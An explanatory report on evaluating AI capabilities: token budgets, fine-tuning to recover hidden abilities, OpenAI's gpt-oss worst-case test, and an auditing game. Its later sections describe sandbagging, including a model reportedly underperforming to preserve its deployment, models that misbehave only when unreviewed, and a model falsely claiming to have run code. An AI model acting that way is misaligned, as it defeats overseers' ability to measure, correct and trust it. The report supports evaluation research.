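McFadyen and colleagues ran AISI's broadest study of test budgets. In the main experiment, they tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They gave each model ten runs per task in the same simple scaffold, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens. A model could revise and resubmit its answer up to 999 times, and in half the runs it was told whether each answer was right. When the context filled up, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The researchers also used existing AISI results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, one with 71 short tasks and the other with a single long task.

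The table compares the six models' average score at the upper end of the budgets other testers normally use with their average score at AISI's limit. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, so that the rows can be compared.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | AISI's limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
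| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the budget rose by little more than a third. Relative to the budget increase, the gain was close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. FrontierMath's figure is less certain because it comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models. Testers who use budgets at the low end of the usual range miss more of a model's capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 to 10 million tokens.

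On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks more compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model giving medical advice has no comparable check. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold or the grading may also have held the scores down.

They then compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens across ten attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted any mark above the median as a success. On the other three benchmarks, the gain was only 3 to 6 points. HealthBench scores had stayed flat as attempts got longer, so a tester who tried only longer attempts would have missed the large gain from repetition.

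Some of that gain probably comes from grading errors, though. Another language model graded the HealthBench answers. Compared with two stronger graders, it marked 17% of answers too high by more than 0.2 on a scale that runs up to 1, and about as many too low. McFadyen and colleagues expect these errors to cancel out. They would in an average, but the highest-scoring of ten answers is more likely than the others to have been overrated.

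Splitting a token budget into several short attempts helps only if each attempt is long enough to make progress. On FrontierMath, splitting began to help when the total budget reached 9 to 10 million tokens, and three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, METR found that several short attempts did better than one long one. According to Joelbkr, METR's researchers expected scores to level off as they added attempts, but the scores kept rising, even though the score within a single attempt typically levels off. Testers who want to claim that a model has reached its limit should try both one long attempt and many short ones.

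Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25 points when the model was told whether each was right and 9 when it wasn't. The lower figure is more realistic for exam questions, since a user who already had the answers would not need the model. For programming tasks, it is fair to include feedback in the test, because a user can run the program and report the result.

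### Long tasks need large budgets

AISI has found some of the largest effects of extra computing in cybersecurity. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports tests in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only with budgets above 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warned that it had enough runs to show this effect but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

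AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to complete a long chain of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The best run on the larger range completed 22 of its 32 steps. By May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished that range in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI estimates that the range would take a human expert about 20 hours, up from its earlier estimate of 14. No model has finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

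AISI compared how long skilled people need for 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time, with wide variation, and a model needs millions of tokens for tasks that take a person an hour. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers the model's time horizon.

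At an 80% success rate, the horizon of the best models on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it comes from extending a fitted curve past the data. In May the longest task in the set took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more.

Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same range of budgets. That is a sixfold gain from a 20-fold increase in tokens. If the horizon grows as the budget to some power a, then

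a = log(6) / log(20) ≈ 0.6

and each doubling of the budget lengthens the horizon by about half. If running out of tokens were the only reason for failure, the horizon should have grown roughly 20-fold, in line with the tokens that longer tasks need. The slower growth suggests that the model also fails long tasks for other reasons, such as mistakes from which it doesn't recover.

The 0.6 is a weak basis for predicting what the model would do with another 20-fold increase, to 1 billion tokens, because it comes from two points, and many curves fit two points. The formula gives 24 hours. If each 20-fold increase instead adds the same number of hours, the answer is a little over 7, and if the curve has already levelled off, it is still 4. The points are also uncertain. In January 2026, after adding more long tasks to its test set, METR (2026) still had an upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon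 that was 2.3 times the estimate. If AISI's 4-hour figure were wrong by that factor in either direction, the same formula would predict anything from under 5 hours to more than 120. Neither organisation could easily check such a prediction with its current tasks, as METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released in the year to July 2026, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reads AISI's charts as showing that the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. AISI has kept the 2.5-million limit in its long-running series so that it can compare old and new models. Without the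 limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The low limit makes sense for a historical series, but such a series shouldn't be used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Choosing a budget and reporting it

Testers should start by estimating how much the people they are worried about could spend. They can then run the model up to that budget, or as close to it as they can afford, and calculate the score at several lower budgets, such as 1, 3, 10 and 30 million tokens. They should plot the scores against budget on a logarithmic axis, because a steady gain per doubling looks as if it is levelling off on a linear one. It also helps to plot the longest tasks separately, because easy tasks that the model always solves can hide a rise in the score on hard ones.

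AISI is working on what it calls *minimum informative budgets*. Testers would raise the computing limit until the model stops solving harder tasks, and treat a failure as informative only beyond that point. They will have to repeat this for each model. In *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests judgements of scientific ideas, Claude models gained the most when the limit rose from 15 to 50 messages, while GPT models levelled off earlier. Using more tokens does not itself indicate greater ability. On the chip-design tasks in *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, and GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

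Irregular suggests also calculating the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It usually falls as the budget rises, then climbs again because the extra tokens go to runs that are already failing. Suppose 40 runs cost an average of $1 each at a low limit and produce one success, at a cost of $40. At a medium limit they cost $4 each and produce ten, at $16 per success. At a high limit they cost $14 each and produce 14, at $40 per success again. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point to avoid overspending. The lowest point shows what an economical user would do, but a test that stopped at the medium limit in this example would miss four successes, which may be the most important results when the concern is a dangerous ability.

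Testers can save money on large tests. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are stable. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts pass@k curves from a limited number of attempts, and predicts results on hard questions from results on easy ones. These forecasts can help testers decide where to spend money, but a forecast that a model will fail is weaker evidence than a failed attempt.

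The published result should include the largest budget tried, the number of attempts, the cost and how fast the score was still rising at that budget. For example, testers might report that a model solved 38% of tasks with up to 50 million tokens and five attempts at each, at an average of $10 per attempt, and that its score was still rising by 4 points with each doubling of the budget. A reader can then see that 38% is a lower bound and that a larger budget would probably raise it.

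### Are such large budgets realistic?

In AISI's March tests, a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. These low costs weaken an objection a developer might raise, that the results reveal little about real use because hardly anyone will spend 50 million tokens on one task.

Testers also need to compare the cost of a run with the value of the work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising compute bills. Models may be using more compute for the same work, or doing larger jobs that would have cost more to give to a person. A $500 run is expensive for an hour's work but cheap if it replaces a week of an expert's time.

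A fixed level of performance also becomes much cheaper over time, according to research reviewed in METR's July note, even though the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. A hobbyist may be able to afford something two years after a model comes out that only a company could afford at first. Newer models tend to gain more from large budgets, mostly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. If a developer keeps the same limit from one model to the next, its tests may therefore miss more each time.

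The objection is stronger for some tasks and users than for others. In *Beyond Success Rate*, higher spending brought more successes on a benchmark of offensive security tasks but hardly any improvement on a defensive one. If the main concern is amateurs with little money, the score at a small budget is the relevant one for now. Testers who have measured the whole curve of score against budget can report the scores at both small and large budgets. When prices fall, they can look up the score for the larger amount of computing that the same money buys, without running the test again.

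## Using fine-tuning to find hidden abilities

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike better prompts, better tools or larger budgets. Testers who can fine-tune a model don't have to guess which wording will bring out an ability. They can train the model on examples of the task done well, or reward it for getting the task right, and then test it again.

### Why training can find what prompting misses

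A model's answers can depend on details of the prompt that a tester might not think to vary. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, testers collect demonstrations, each consisting of a question x and a good answer y. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce

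loss = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. For each weight, the algorithm calculates whether a small increase or decrease would make the good answer more likely. This is a far more systematic search than rewording a prompt. The testers also don't need to know why the model was failing. Whether it had a habit of giving short answers or was deliberately underperforming, the good answer had a low probability, and training raises it.

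Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches. Testers can prompt a *helpful-only* model, a version that doesn't refuse requests, or fine-tune a model on the specific dangerous task. The helpful-only model is more convenient because testers can use the same one for many evaluations. Testers who fine-tune have to decide whether to use demonstrations or rewards, how many examples to collect, and whether examples of a safer, related task will do. They still need the tests described earlier, since fine-tuning alone won't show how much a new tool or scaffold would add.

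### Experiments with password-locked models

Researchers know of few natural cases in which testers missed an ability, so Greenblatt and colleagues created their own. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The main tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without using the password and compared the resulting scores with those the models got when given the password.

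On the tasks that required a long answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, which is multiple choice, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama but often far below their hidden ability, however many examples they were trained on. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from that test.

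Fine-tuning on examples from one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, usually restored performance across the whole subject. When a model had been locked in both programming and mathematics, examples of one also restored the other. This usually worked even if each subject had its own password, though the results on MMLU varied. Such generalization is useful for testers who cannot safely write demonstrations of the most dangerous tasks. But examples from subjects that had not been locked were not very effective, and when an ability is naturally hidden, testers don't know which subjects are hidden with it.

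### Rewards instead of demonstrations

Testers sometimes can't write a good answer but can recognize one, for example by running a program to see if it works. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several ways of training on such judgements. In *expert iteration*, the model attempts many problems, the testers train it on the best attempts, and the improved model tries again. The researchers ran 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in all, on tasks where one good demonstration had often been enough.

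Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors, provided the locked model sometimes got the answer right. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were hardly any correct solutions to reward. A model locked to produce random words did not improve at all. If reward training brings no gain, testers should therefore count how many attempts earned a reward. If almost none did, the model had little to learn from, and the result is weak evidence that the ability is absent. Adding some mediocre demonstrations often led to high scores in fewer steps than using rewards alone.

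### How fine-tuning compares with other methods

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with three methods that don't change the model's weights. In *few-shot prompting*, testers put worked examples in the prompt. In *prefilling*, they write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. In *activation steering*, they add a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's activations as it runs. Fine-tuning worked best, few-shot prompting and prefilling did moderately well, and activation steering was ineffective.

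They also made the lock harder to undo with a technique called *circuit-breaking*. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses the same two kinds of lock and explains the difference. An ordinary password-locked model learns to give wrong answers when the password is missing. Circuit-breaking adds further training that also changes the model's internal representations.

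On multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, prompting methods could recover the hidden ability from both kinds of model, especially when combined. On programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models, whether they were trained on the task itself or just to stop refusing. A team that had checked its prompting methods only on multiple-choice questions could therefore trust them too much on longer tasks. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the necessary access.

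### Are artificial locks too easy to undo?

Fine-tuning may have succeeded in these experiments partly because of how researchers build the locks. Greenblatt and colleagues trained each model on good answers with the password and poor ones without it, so the good answers may have been easier to recover than a natural hidden ability would be. They were also surprised to find that training locked models on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks. The success of training on good answers is less impressive if even poor answers can partly unlock a model.

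One experiment tested whether abilities are harder to recover when a model learns to hide them from the start of training. It used very small models, with 18 million weights, trained to hide half of a set of simple functions. Recovering the hidden functions took two to four times as much data as it did in models that had learned to hide them later. The number of demonstrations needed was still small, but the models and the task were so simple that this may not hold for a modern chat model.

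*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which also had success with training, warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to model a developer who deliberately hides abilities from auditors. Such a developer might make the weights resistant to fine-tuning.

Locked models are therefore better for ruling methods out than for estimating how often a method works. If a method cannot find an ability that researchers hid in a simple way, testers should not trust it to find one that nobody knows about. Even if it finds the hidden ability nine times out of ten, its detection rate could be much lower for abilities that nobody hid deliberately.

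Some evidence comes from models that nobody locked. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned chat models from the Qwen2.5 family on 29 examples of step-by-step reasoning by DeepSeek R1, a stronger model. The 32-billion-weight version improved substantially at reasoning, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse. The researchers conclude that the largest model already had the ability, which seems likely, since 29 examples are very few for learning to reason. But large models may simply learn faster from the same examples.

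### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

Suppose a model solves 10% of tasks before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards. The training may have brought out an ability the model already had, or taught it a new one. Comparing the two scores can't show which happened, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without that ability can both score 10% at the start.

How much this matters depends on who can train the model. If the weights are public, an attacker can repeat the training, so the 70% counts whether the training revealed the skill or taught it, although teaching a new skill usually takes more data and expertise. If outsiders can only send prompts, the difference is important because a clever prompt may bring out an ability that needed one training example, but probably not one that took thousands of expert examples to teach. Counting an ability of the second kind would exaggerate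 the risk from users who can't train the model.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the type of training does not determine whether it brings out an old ability or creates a new one. They use a model's *accessible support*, the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with a limited budget, to tell the two apart. Training that makes those behaviours more likely is elicitation, and training that adds to the set is creation. Demonstrations from a stronger model can add to the set, while reinforcement learning may only make a rare behaviour common.

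A little mathematics shows how large that second effect can be. Many forms of reinforcement learning penalize a model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability q of an answer y is

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where p₀ is its old probability, R its reward, β the strength of the penalty, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts will be right 96% of the time. It looks like a new ability, but the model could already produce every one of those answers. If the model was right once in a billion attempts, the same training raises its success rate to only about 1 in 45,000. In practice it might not improve at all, because it would have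 to stumble on a correct answer before anyone could reward it.

Testers can look for such rare successes by running the model many times before training it, as Yue and colleagues did. If the model never succeeds, the ability may be absent or well hidden. A password-locked model that imitates a very weak one may fail every time, even though one demonstration would unlock it.

### Measuring how much the model had to learn

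Another approach is to measure how much training the improvement required. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and calculated how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of it. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 10,000 is one in 800,000. So few parameters can hardly store a complicated new skill, but they may be enough to direct the model towards one it already has.

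The amount of information that a model takes from its training examples is a more general measure. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define it using the cost of each correct answer in bits, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave that answer. A correct answer to which the model gave a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits, and one of which it was certain costs nothing. *Excess description length* (EDL) is

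EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

where n is the number of training examples, ℓᵢ is the cost of example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average cost on new examples. The sum in brackets shows how much the answers surprised the model as it learned, and n · L is the surprise that would remain after training. The difference is the useful information the model absorbed.

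Two hypothetical models begin by guessing at four-choice questions, with a loss of 2 bits per question. Both train on 1,000 questions and finish with an average loss of 0.2 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 87% for the right answer. One model has a latent ability, so its loss falls from 2 bits on the first question to 0.6 on the second and 0.2 from the third onwards. The other has to learn the subject, and its loss falls steadily from 2 to 0.2 over the whole set.

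| | Latent ability | No ability at first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first answer | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Total cost of 1,000 answers during training | 202.2 bits | 1,100 bits |
| Cost of 1,000 new answers after training | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Excess description length | 2.2 bits | 900 bits |

The two models have the same scores before and after training, but one absorbed about 400 times as much information. Donoway and colleagues suggest checking the measurement by training on random answers. Neither model could learn anything from these that helped with new questions, so the EDL would be about zero.

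A single demonstration can have a large effect partly because, when a model already has several relevant skills, the example only has to show which one to use. A four-choice answer can carry at most 2 bits of information, far less than a page of working can. This fits the finding that locked models needed more examples for MMLU than for tasks with long answers.

In experiments on several families of models, *Bits That Count* found that bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. According to Donoway and colleagues, when a model already has the ability, the information it absorbs per example falls steadily as the training set grows. When the model has to learn the ability, this amount may rise at first, as the examples begin to cover all the ideas needed. In one kind of experiment, researchers first taught a model a skill such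 as multiplication, using a different notation. When they then trained it on the target task, it behaved like a model with a latent ability and needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This is good evidence that EDL responds to what the model knew beforehand, because the researchers had taught it that knowledge themselves.

The measure has several weaknesses for safety testing. It depends on the training algorithm, so testers should compare models only under the same procedure. It covers supervised fine-tuning and would need more work to apply to reinforcement learning. A model may also pick up information about the required format, such as beginning every answer with the same phrase. To exclude this from the result, testers should score only the answer itself.

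Rare skills are a more serious difficulty. If a model learns a rule that saves 1 bit per question but applies to only 1% of the questions, the average saving is 0.01 bits. A newly taught dangerous skill could therefore produce a very small EDL on a broad test, which testers might mistake for a sign of latent ability. They can reduce this risk with a test set that covers only that skill. Many real results will also fall between 2.2 and 900 bits, for instance when a model has most of a skill but lacks one step. In such cases, comparing the model with one believed to lack the skill is more useful than looking for a fixed boundary.

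### Training only a fraction of the weights

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply a similar idea to behaviour that a model shows only in unusual circumstances. They train the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a random fraction p of the trainable weights change. For the larger models, these weights belong to a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that testers can train while leaving the original model alone. The measure is

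R = (score with a fraction p trained) / (score with all trained)

where the score is another model's rating of how strongly the answers show the behaviour. If the rating is 51 after training 5% of the weights and 80 after training all of them, R is 0.64. A high R suggests that the model needed only a small push because the tendency was already there.

Kane and colleagues built five pairs of 8-billion-weight models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, but only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The other always behaved well. The researchers could not tell the two apart using ten prompting attacks, including prefilling and asking the model to play a character. But when they trained 5% of each model's weights on examples of the bad behaviour, the misbehaving model learned it faster in all five pairs.

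Auditors won't usually have a matching model without the hidden behaviour, so the researchers also trained each misbehaving model on all five behaviours to see which it learned most readily. In four cases, this was the behaviour the model already had. The method failed for laziness (completing only part of a list) because no model learned this easily, including the one that already did it.

Kane and colleagues then tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight chat model with a hidden behaviour that nobody had put there on purpose. In a large automated search for prompts that made the model behave strangely, other researchers had found some that made it falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adapter, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.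 When they trained all the weights, the difference disappeared because the model could learn any of the three. An auditor using ordinary fine-tuning could therefore have produced all three and might have concluded that all three were hidden in the model.

This method tests behaviours, not capabilities. Qwen can surely write an angry reply if asked, so an R of 0.00 is evidence about its habits but doesn't show that it can't write one. Kane and colleagues did not try the method on capabilities, though Donoway's results with very few parameters suggest that a similar comparison might work for them.

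The method also needs examples of the behaviour an auditor is looking for. On a set of seven models from other researchers, the examples only had to resemble the hidden behaviour, but it's unclear how closely. The method doesn't identify what triggers the behaviour, and the auditor has to try several fractions to find the best one to train. Gemma 3, a Google model that tends to express distress in long conversations, needed 15–25% in one experiment and only 5% in another. Kane and colleagues don't know how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, and they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

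### When nobody can write a good answer

Demonstrations and rewards both depend on someone who can produce or recognize a good answer. If a model is better than the available experts, training it to imitate them could hide the ability that testers want to find.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, therefore trained models on their own judgements. The method, called Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with a set of claims and a few random true-or-false labels. It adds and revises labels one at a time, looking for a set with a high value of

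U = α · P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method could label everything true. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it produced.

| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
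| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender from the text | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | Human opinions | 65.5% | 68.0% |

Wen and colleagues included the gender task because models are much better at it than people. Five human annotators got about 60% right, and training on human guesses did not bring out the model's full ability. The method brought out nearly all of it without using any correct answers.

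These tasks all involve judging text, while a dangerous task may require a model to plan or build something. But a model that can judge answers can also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues did this with a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

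The method finds whatever idea best organizes the examples for the model, which may not be the one the testers have in mind. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to know this rule, and its accuracy was no better than chance.

The problem is harder when the model finds a convincing but wrong pattern. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods of this kind, including one that had produced labels about as accurate as Wen's with less computation. They added distracting features to the examples, such as a character who agreed with one of the answers. They also used very uneven training sets, including one in which 99% of the computer commands were safe, and mixed mathematics with political opinions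 that have no correct answer. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

Canavan and colleagues think the results of earlier experiments may have been too optimistic, because the data in those experiments avoided these problems. Testers looking for dangerous abilities are likely to face them, since malicious examples are often rare and the hardest questions may have no settled answer. If such a method raises a model's score on questions with known answers, it has found a real ability. If the score doesn't rise, the model may have learned to sort the examples by something irrelevant, so testers should not treat this as evidence that the ability is missing.

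### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated the risk of publishing the weights of gpt-oss. Before the release, the researchers used fine-tuning to try to make the larger version of the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Developers had usually tested open models by checking how often they refused harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The researchers had in mind an attacker with technical skill and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

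They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared gpt-oss with leading open models from other developers to see how much its release would add to what attackers already had.

Training raised gpt-oss's biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On one set of questions, the released version had scored zero only because it refused to answer. After training, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points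 higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model.

In cybersecurity, the gain was within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. The researchers also tried other methods, including demonstrations and a scaffold that chose among several possible actions, but none added more than 4 percentage points. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

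This is much stronger evidence than a count of refusals, because few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's training methods. The biology result also shows how misleading the released version's score alone would have been. The cybersecurity result is less convincing as an upper limit, because many failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early, and some of these would count as spurious under METR's procedure. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biological knowledge OpenAI filtered out of the original training data.

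When comparing gpt-oss with other open models, Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. But even a correct finding that a new model adds little to the existing risk would be limited reassurance. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add a little and together pass the threshold, so they want developers to consider a model's absolute level of risk as well.

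Nobody can recall published weights, so the conclusion has to hold for every training method invented later. OpenAI could keep checking it by fine-tuning the same weights as methods improve. If gpt-oss then scored well above its 2025 results, the difference would directly measure how much the original test had missed.

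## Models that do worse, or behave differently, when tested

Most of the failures described so far come from the testers' methods, such as a poor prompt, a missing tool or a small budget. But a score can also be too low because the model refuses to answer or gives worse answers than it could.

### Three causes of a low score

Refusals are the easiest cause to spot, because testers can count them in the transcripts and repeat the test on a helpful-only version.

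Developers can also accidentally train a model to answer badly without refusing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes two ways this could happen. *Unlearning*, training meant to erase a dangerous skill, may only suppress it. Training against refusals may remove explicit refusals but leave the model giving poor answers instead. In both cases, the wrong answers in the transcript look like ignorance. A malicious developer could do the same on purpose to get a model past its safety tests.

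In deliberate sandbagging, a model infers that a high score would lead to something it is disposed to avoid, so it does worse on the test. For example, it may have read that its developers will remove a skill if it scores too well. The wrong answers may look the same as those caused by bad training, but the problem could be harder to fix, because a model that reasons about its situation might do well in the training meant to unlock its abilities and underperform again afterwards.

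### How often sandbagging happens

AISI has looked for sandbagging in its tests of leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but found no evidence of any model attempting this spontaneously.

That is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that sandbagging is very rare. AISI has studied more than 30 systems. Even if it had checked 30 of them for sandbagging, with a method that catches every case, and found none, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. A model that sandbagged well might also escape notice.

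More recently, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark underperformed to preserve its deployment when tested by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. In its written reasoning, the model named Apollo and METR and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", or set-ups meant to tempt a model into misbehaving. Because Apollo constructed these scenarios, the result shows that the model may underperform when it has a reason to, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary test of biology or programming.

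Operators therefore have no good estimate of how often 2026 models sandbag. In its review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR said its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment was evaluation awareness, and it rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

### A game with two sandbagging models

For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit research group FAR.AI tested whether investigators could catch a sandbagging model. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team of about the same size had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had made the models.

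The sandbagging models were password-locked, meaning that they imitated a much weaker model on some or all of the tests unless given the right trigger. Each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the trigger on at least one test, which showed that it still had the ability. The other three models were decoys. The builders gave two decoys and one sandbagging model odd habits that might attract suspicion.

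The tests covered general reasoning, programming, difficult science questions, computer security and tic-tac-toe. The investigators saw the scores and could compare each model with a small model they knew to be honest, but they couldn't use comparisons between the five suspect models as evidence. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes on the models' activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model. Nobody told them their results between the phases.

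The table gives the investigators' estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Decoy that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Decoy that sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on computer security; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
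| Yew | The honest comparison model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

To win, the investigators had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to all three decoys, and support their accusations with clear evidence. They probably exaggerated some of their estimates to meet these limits. After the first phase, they had classified only Oak correctly, and wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase they correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging and Maple as honest, but reversed their correct verdict on Oak. They finished with two of the five models right, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

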